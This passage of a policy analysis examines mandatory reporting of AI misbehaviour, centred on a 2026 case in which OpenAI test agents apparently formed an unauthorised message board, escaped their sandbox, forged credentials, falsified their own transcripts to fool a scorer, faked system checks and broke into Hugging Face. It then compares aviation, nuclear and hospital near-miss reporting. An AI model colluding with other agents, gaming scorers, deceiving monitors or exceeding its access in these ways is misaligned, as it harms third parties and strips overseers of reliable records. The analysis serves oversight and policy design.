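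The false claim about a routine check shows a drawback of the bill's broader approach. An agent may make such claims often, and many could be careless mistakes. A company following the federal guidance could leave them out as insignificant, but the bill's clause on deception has no minimum severity.

### Too many reports

Uninstructed actions may be too common for developers to report individually. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations between July and October 2026. The article's own count suggests there were probably more than 80.

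An agency could easily handle 80 reports in four months, but those are only the publicly documented cases. Monitoring inside companies could reveal thousands more, even for a model that breaks its limits as rarely as Mythos Preview. Each might qualify under Moran's bill as an attempt to circumvent safeguards.

As an invented example, suppose five developers each find 1,000 cases a week and each official can assess ten reports a day. The agency would need 100 full-time officials to assess every case. Most of the reports would probably be trivial, and officials might overlook the few that were not.

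Regulators could reduce the burden by sorting events into tiers. The following is one possible arrangement:

| Severity | Example | How the developer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent has escaped its environment and is still active | Immediately |
| Serious | A model forges a log or deliberately fails a safety test | Individually, within seven days |
| Minor | An agent repeatedly tries a blocked command | In a quarterly summary |

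If 990 of each developer's 1,000 weekly cases were minor, the agency would receive 50 individual reports a week instead of 5,000, few enough for one official to assess.

Moran's bill already provides for faster reporting of imminent or ongoing risks, and it directs the Secretary to minimise undue burden. But its seven-day limit applies to every reportable activity, so Congress would probably have to amend the bill before the Secretary could accept quarterly summaries. As the bill stands, a developer might be able to combine a week's minor cases in one report if it described them in enough detail.

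NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reports from continuous information sharing among developers, researchers and governments. Summaries of minor cases would work much like information sharing because they would be useful mainly for showing patterns. If the rate at which a company's agents circumvented restrictions rose from one completion in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the increase could matter more than any single case.

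Such a summary would have to include the number of completions monitored and any changes to the monitors. Otherwise, a company that installed a better monitor might appear to have a worse model.

The main danger of tiers is that a company could classify an important warning as minor. Anthropic had already seen mild recklessness in its models but did not foresee how severe it could become. Regulators could guard against misclassification by requiring companies to include a random sample of minor cases with each summary. The EU's Code already requires random samples from relevant evaluations.

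### Deciding what is significant

Tiers still require someone to judge which events are serious. An action could be significant because of its consequences or because of what it reveals about the model. A forged log that hides a few hours of computing time is significant only for the second reason. A company that considered only consequences would in effect restore the harm threshold. The rest of the federal definition supports a broader interpretation, because it concerns controls and oversight rather than damage.

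The agencies could make the judgement easier by specifying facts that a reviewer can check. For example, they could treat an event as significant if an agent hid what it had done, used credentials nobody had given it, disabled a monitor or kept trying after a control blocked it. Engineers might still disagree about borderline cases, but they would no longer need to estimate how much an event had increased the risk of catastrophe. The agencies would also need to keep a general category for misbehaviour nobody had anticipated.

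While the guidance remains voluntary, a company has little reason to argue about the word "significant", because it can choose not to report. The definition would matter much more if Congress or the task force made the guidance binding. They could then require a company to record the events it considered insignificant and let an auditor review a sample.

### Reporting an action before explaining it

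Another objection is that developers cannot tell what a model intended from its actions. A false log entry could be an attempt to deceive, a software fault or a bad guess. If a reporting duty depends on the model's intentions, a company may report harmless errors as deception, or spend weeks arguing that a real attempt to deceive was accidental.

The federal definition largely avoids this problem. A company must establish what the operator permitted, what the agent did and whether an adversary directed it, but not why the agent acted. The agencies ask for an explanation, but an event can qualify before the company has a convincing one.

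Moran's bill depends more on a model's aims because it covers attempts to deceive and evade. However, its phrase "behavior expressing" suggests that developers should judge by what they can observe. They need only reasonably believe that reportable activity has occurred, and must update their reports as they learn more. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have reported its models' break-ins with its first explanation in July and corrected that explanation in September.

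Some precursors cannot be identified from behaviour alone. A model that deliberately fails a hacking test and a model that cannot hack may both score low. The developer might learn the difference from the model's written reasoning, or from a later test in which it performs much better. Without such evidence, the developer would have no reason to suspect deception and so nothing to report.

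## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Probably no rule required the company to report those signs. California officials took the view that the company did not have to report the break-in either.

### From missing files to a break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the breach to training tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access. It tried and failed to break into Artifactory, the service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

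| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first request on the message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents taking a hacking test gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
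| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. Staff discover the takeover and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
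| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

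About 1,200 of the agents found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

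The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring, fairly cautiously, what it could do.

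### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

By 8 July, OpenAI's agents had shown several precursors of misalignment. They had communicated without permission, reached the internet despite OpenAI's attempt to prevent it, and taken over a service they were only supposed to use.

Some of these events reached beyond OpenAI. In May, agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website the same month. If the report is correct, an outside party was harmed before OpenAI's staff raised their first security alert about the message board.

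Staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem. The first came in late May, when a team saw the forbidden internet access. The second came on 27 June, when responders correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. The third came on 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory. They removed the agents' access, fixed the flaws and told the software's maker, and testing resumed two days later.

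The July response dealt with the software flaw but not with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or grasp its significance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. In terms of the stages a finding must pass, staff noticed the behaviour but the company did not recognise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

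OpenAI found other precursors only when it searched old training records after the breach. In one training run, agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy earned a high score, which strengthened the behaviour.

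No rule clearly required a report before 9 July. The agents openly asked for help in their notes, so they did not obviously deceive OpenAI. The takeover of 26 June involved a forged credential, which comes closer to deception, but OpenAI could have denied that it materially increased catastrophic risk. None of the EU's listed harms had clearly occurred. New York's law had not taken effect, and Moran's bill, which would probably have covered much of this behaviour, had only just reached Congress.

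### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI models, analysed 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

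OpenAI set an 18-day window for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. In practice, almost all the data came from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. They also agreed not to pursue several others:

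- what had happened in training since May
- what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

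The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did in July but not why staff had let the test continue in June. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants broader investigations that examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

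OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They could not question the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down, and there was so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they praised OpenAI's staff for their cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

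### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents on the board soon worked out how to calculate the hidden text without using the required flaw. But they wrote that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, and they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

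When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
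|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the first two motives are hard to separate. The attack was also unnecessary. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they had calculated.

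The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent refused to take part. The investigators found three to six cases across all the transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. An agent might appear to run one command while running another or returning invented output. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they found were small experiments, although larger or subtler falsification would have been harder to detect.

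When agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, their target was always the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. But they found that agents often planned ways around automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, including faking the routine checks OpenAI used to confirm its systems were working.

The two reports seem to differ on which records were falsified. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found false output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The statements may refer to different runs or records. The difference matters because a monitor that relies on a false record may miss what an agent did.

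### Whether California required a report

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The breach was therefore reportable only as SB 53's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

State officials thought the breach did not qualify. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which condition the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records.

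The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". Whether ExploitGym was such an evaluation is part of the dispute. Some press accounts make the law look narrower than it is. KQED reports that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception clause, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local implies that incidents of any kind are reportable only if they happen outside an evaluation.

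OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was designed to elicit "this behavior", because the test elicits hacking, which often involves getting past controls by trickery. OpenAI had also deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. The better reading is that "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one specified flaw and would fail if it used another method, and faking OpenAI's system checks was not part of the test. The case for applying the exception is even weaker for the events of early May, which happened during ordinary training tasks. For those events, however, OpenAI could argue that a model still in training was not yet a frontier model.

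**Did the agents deceive OpenAI?** The falsified records suggest that they did, because OpenAI built the test and its staff use transcripts to see what agents have done. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, mostly to get a better mark, and a company could reasonably treat that as cheating on a test rather than an attempt to subvert oversight. The forged credentials and faked system checks are stronger evidence, because they helped agents get past controls that protected OpenAI's own network. To exclude them, OpenAI would have to argue that deceiving a company's software is not deceiving the company. The clause would then cover very little, because software does most of the monitoring.

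The hardest condition requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. In its report, OpenAI called the breach the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot. SB 53 also treats a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible route to catastrophe.

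On the other hand, the agents were after test scores, and nothing they did came close to a catastrophe as the law defines it. OpenAI could add that its models behave much better under normal conditions. In a test it built after the breach, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But this argument is weak for internal use, because OpenAI's research models often run without those protections.

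A cautious company would have filed a report, but a court might not have required one. The deadline could also depend on when OpenAI discovered each problem. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a report on that basis would have been due by 4 August. If it learned about the falsified records later, the 15 days for reporting the deception might also have started later.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Only his office can sue over a missed report, so the investigation could lead to the first court ruling on what the deception clause means. His office could also examine whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

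Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because that bill's definition did not require deception. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but a successful attack on another company would have made that hard to argue.

### The notice to the European Union

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI had a stronger reason to do so than to file a report in California, because the EU's Code of Practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The agents also took private data from Hugging Face, which could infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights.

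The internal model was never meant for release, so OpenAI could argue that EU rules did not cover it. But GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, and agents running on it had entered Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. If the breach had involved only the internal model, the case for a report would have been weaker, although the harm could have been the same.

GovAI's summary of its brief mentions no response from the AI Office. From 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Commission could have used its new powers to demand documents or access to the models, but the notice did not guarantee an outside investigation. The public details came from the companies and the investigators OpenAI had invited.

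The breach also triggered few general disclosure duties in the United States. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. Disclosures under those laws could reveal that a breach had happened, but the laws would not require a company to explain why its agents had carried it out.

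### What a mandatory report would have added

OpenAI voluntarily went public the day after it learned that its agents were responsible, two weeks before a report to California would have been due under SB 53. Its later report is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91, far more than the short description that the law requires. A report to the state would not have been a public disclosure. The publicity also prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

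OpenAI had little choice about whether the July breach became public. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and its records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI revealed the May and June warnings only in August. By then, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web.

A mandatory report would have been most useful before the breach. The table shows when reports would have been due if a law had covered what staff saw on each occasion. The deadlines come from New York's law, Moran's bill and California's law, and run from the day staff noticed the activity.

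| Staff noticed | Within 72 hours | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents using Artifactory to reach other systems | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: takeover of Artifactory | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |

Under any of the three deadlines, a report on the May sighting would have reached the government a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A report on the June alert, if filed at the 15-day deadline, would have arrived a day too late. An early report might not have prevented the breach, since an official would still have had to understand it and persuade OpenAI to pause its tests. But it would have created a record outside the company of what staff knew, a subject the August investigation was not allowed to examine.

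A reporting duty would also have depended on the people who decided in June to let the test continue. If they did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, they might not have thought it worth reporting. A rule that listed specific behaviour, such as unauthorised communication between agents, would have left less to their judgement.

OpenAI is now writing rules of this kind for its own staff. They will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and how urgently. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Legislators could attach a reporting duty to the same triggers, so that a company would also have to tell a regulator when it had to escalate an alert to its security team.

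OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received a relevant alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

### Investigations, preserved data and tracing agents

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. If a regulator set the scope, investigators could ask why OpenAI's staff resumed testing on 7 July, and a company could not limit them to the days when its agents behaved most dramatically. Investigators would also need time and computing power, which METR and Redwood received largely on OpenAI's terms.

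California has taken a step towards building a supply of qualified investigators. In August its legislature passed SB 813, which would give a state agency until January 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Certification alone would not give those organisations access to a company after an incident.

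GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. The Hugging Face investigation shows the need for this, because most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate the times from other evidence. A law could require developers to keep complete, timestamped records of what agents do and to store them where agents cannot alter them.

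Preserving a model is useful only if investigators can run it. OpenAI encrypted the internal model and restricted access to it, which was a sensible precaution after the breach. But it meant the investigators could not test the model in slightly different situations, the way Anthropic tested Mythos 5. A regulator could require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can test in a secure environment.

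The third proposal is to make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents three days later, when OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face recognised them. Without that match, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human attacker, and OpenAI might have treated its own alert as an internal matter.

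Developers could attach an identifier to everything their agents send over the internet, but an agent that wanted to avoid detection might try to remove it. In July, after Hugging Face rejected requests from some of OpenAI's agents as automated traffic from an OpenAI server, the agents similarly looked for connections that would make them appear to be ordinary home users. Developers would therefore need to add the identifier at a point in the network that their agents cannot control. Even that would not identify an agent that escaped through a route its developer did not know about, as these agents had.

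## What near-miss reporting has achieved in other industries

OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the public learned of those warnings only in August. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had similar problems, and each has built a system for learning from events that did little or no damage. Reports have led to many specific repairs and rule changes, although nobody can say how many accidents they have prevented. The systems differ in ways that matter for AI, especially in who reports and who decides what an event means.

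### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

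The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because it expected its own enforcement role to discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Reporting began in April 1976 and is voluntary. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Most of the others came from private pilots and flight attendants. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each submitted a few hundred.

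Pilots have a strong personal reason to report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the FAA's policy, under which the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection has several conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
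- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA then sends back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, removes identifying details from its own records, and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database, but many never reach it. Some years ago, InvestigateWest reported that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

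When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert about confusing pavement at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts had inconsistent information about a holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA has no power to order such changes. From 2014 to 2023, it received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, roughly one for every 600 reports.

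NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". American flying became much safer over those 50 years, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the trend can't show how much the reports contributed.

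### Scoring a nuclear near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can estimate how close a particular event came to disaster, within the limits of its models. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that brought a reactor closer to core damage, meaning serious damage to its fuel. The programme grew out of a 1978 review, which recommended analysing such precursors as they appeared, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

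Nuclear plant operators must file reports on listed kinds of event, and the regulator works out which ones matter. In recent years, between 100 and 200 reports a year have received a full initial review, which screens out about 85% of reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts examine the rest, some in great detail.

The score depends on what kind of event it was. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

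CCDP = P(core damage | the disruption and the faults that were present)

If equipment was faulty but nothing disrupted the plant, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is normally a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, though the threshold for disruptions can be slightly higher at some plants. A precursor is "important" if it scores at least 10⁻⁴ and "significant" if it scores at least 10⁻³. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

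A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 shows how the scoring works. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) describes winds that damaged all six of the plant's connections to outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, so operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours. The core was undamaged, and inspectors found no more than minor violations.

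To score the storm, analysts took the NRC's existing risk model of the plant and changed it to match the day:

1. They set the probability of losing outside power to 1, because it had happened, and the probabilities of all other initial disruptions to 0.
2. They marked the clogged strainer as failed and a firewater pump as out for maintenance, while allowing for the chance that operators would bypass the strainer or restore the pump.
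3. They assumed that outside power could not return within 12 hours.
4. They left most equipment that had worked, including the diesel generators, with a realistic chance of failing.

The fourth step is what makes a near miss measurable. The generators ran throughout the storm, but the model asks what would have followed if they hadn't. It then adds up the probabilities of every sequence of further failures that ends in core damage. These were the largest:

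| Further failures after the loss of outside power | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and power does not return within 30 minutes | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 35% |
| Both generators fail; backup cooling works, but operators can't vent the reactor's containment and power does not return within 12 hours | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
| Both generators fail, then the portable generators also fail | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
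| Both generators fail and operators do not declare a prolonged blackout | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| All other sequences | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About a third |

After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the storm's mean score was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250. That is more than 400 times the plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. A relief valve that failed to open at the South Texas Project in October 2024 scored 3 × 10⁻⁶ in NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025). Both events are precursors, but the storm's score was about 270 times the valve failure's.

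The score is less exact than it looks. The analysts' 90% range for the storm ran from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. Leaving the portable emergency equipment out of the analysis would have raised the score about tenfold, and assuming that staff were five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment would have more than doubled it. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* records a preliminary score of 10⁻³, high enough to make the storm a significant precursor. Analysts lowered the score after the plant's owner and an industry group commented. The revision may well have been correct, but it shows that companies can dispute scores as well as definitions.

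The NRC then applied the result beyond Iowa by estimating what a similar storm would do at eight plants of different designs and publishing a notice about the lessons. Over one decade, the programme identified 138 precursors, according to an NRC annual report. As of mid-2024, the most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where staff found cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel.

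The programme scores events whether or not anyone was at fault, and it is independent of the NRC's licensing work. It is connected to enforcement, though, because for 62% of the precursors in that decade, analysts reused risk evaluations that the NRC had made when assessing faults in a plant's performance.

### What hospitals fail to report

American hospitals rely heavily on voluntary reports from their own staff. A nurse who gives the wrong dose, or catches one in time, describes the event in the hospital's reporting system, and a safety team decides whether to investigate. Hospitals can also share reports with patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals.

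Medicine has better evidence than most industries about what incident reporting systems miss, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers identified cases of harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and found that hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of them. Of the 40 reported events in the sample, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change in policy or practice.

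Hospital administrators said that staff had not thought of about six in ten of all the harmful events as something to report. They said about another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear was not the main explanation they gave. The inspector general recommended a list of reportable events, which would directly address the more common problem of staff not recognizing what to report.

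A study of three hospitals found an even lower rate. Classen and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2011) compared voluntary reports with two other methods, one of which used clues in patients' records to find possible harm. The three methods together found 393 harmful events, of which voluntary reports identified only four.

These studies measured harm, which leaves traces in a patient's record. Near misses often don't, so their reporting rate is harder to measure and could be lower still. Reports from other people can fill some of the gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

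### Why report counts can mislead

The number of reports depends on how often things go wrong and on how often people notice and report them:

reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events reported

Suppose an airline has 1,000 dangerous events in one year and staff report half of them. The next year it has 600, and staff report 90%. Reports rise from 500 to 540 even though the number of dangerous events has fallen by 40%.

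NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. When the count climbed back above 100,000 in 2023, NASA called this a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the count alone is not enough to tell whether people were reporting more readily, flying more or facing more danger.

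Incentives also change how many reports people file. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a new programme for air traffic controllers that produced far more voluntary reports than before. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a flying instructor tells pilots to have their forms ready because the local control tower has been citing someone every week. Pilots who took this advice would file more reports even if they flew no worse.

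Researchers can estimate how complete incident reports are by comparing them with an independent source of information. Wei and Heim describe one such estimate, which found that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The contrast with hospitals suggests that completeness depends heavily on the kind of event, since people easily notice a bird strike and have little reason to hide it.

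The number of reported AI incidents also depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. Anthropic's count of known incidents multiplied in 2026 after it searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts and found acts the models had committed months earlier. A regulator that treated the company with the most reports as the most dangerous would discourage such searches.

### Heinrich's ratio

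Safety managers have often treated near misses as a way to predict accidents. The idea comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he claimed that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 caused minor injuries and one caused a major injury. If these proportions were fixed, and minor and serious accidents had the same causes, a company could prevent serious injuries by reducing minor accidents, and could estimate the risk of serious injury by counting them.

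Nobody can check Heinrich's original figures because his underlying records are no longer available, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele noted in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Later evidence also contradicts the claim that serious and minor accidents rise and fall together. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in the Finnish construction industry tended to be more common when the rate of other accidents was lower.

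The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows the danger of relying on the ratio. BP had been pleased with its falling injury rates before the explosion, which killed 15 workers. An independent panel concluded that BP had wrongly treated those rates as evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them does little to reduce the risk of an explosion.

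The NRC's programme avoids this mistake by weighing events instead of counting them. A simple count would have treated the Iowa storm and the valve in Texas equally, as one precursor each. A single near miss can also be enough of a warning. If TWA's pilots had heard about the other airline's narrow escape near Dulles, the crew of Flight 514 might not have made the same error.

Minor misbehaviour by AI models therefore predicts serious misbehaviour only if the two share a cause. Sometimes they do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's break-in involved recklessness and biased reasoning, which it had already seen in milder forms. But a model trained not to commit small, obvious violations might still be willing to commit a large, hidden one. A fall in minor reports would then be misleading, as BP's injury rates were.

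### What carries over to AI

The nuclear method would be hard to copy for AI, although it is the most appealing because it would let regulators rank harmless events by how much they matter. It works because engineers know how a reactor core overheats, which systems can prevent it and roughly how often those systems fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how misalignment would lead to catastrophe. If an AI model forges a log, no one can calculate the probability that it, or a successor, would later cause mass casualties. Any estimate, whether 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

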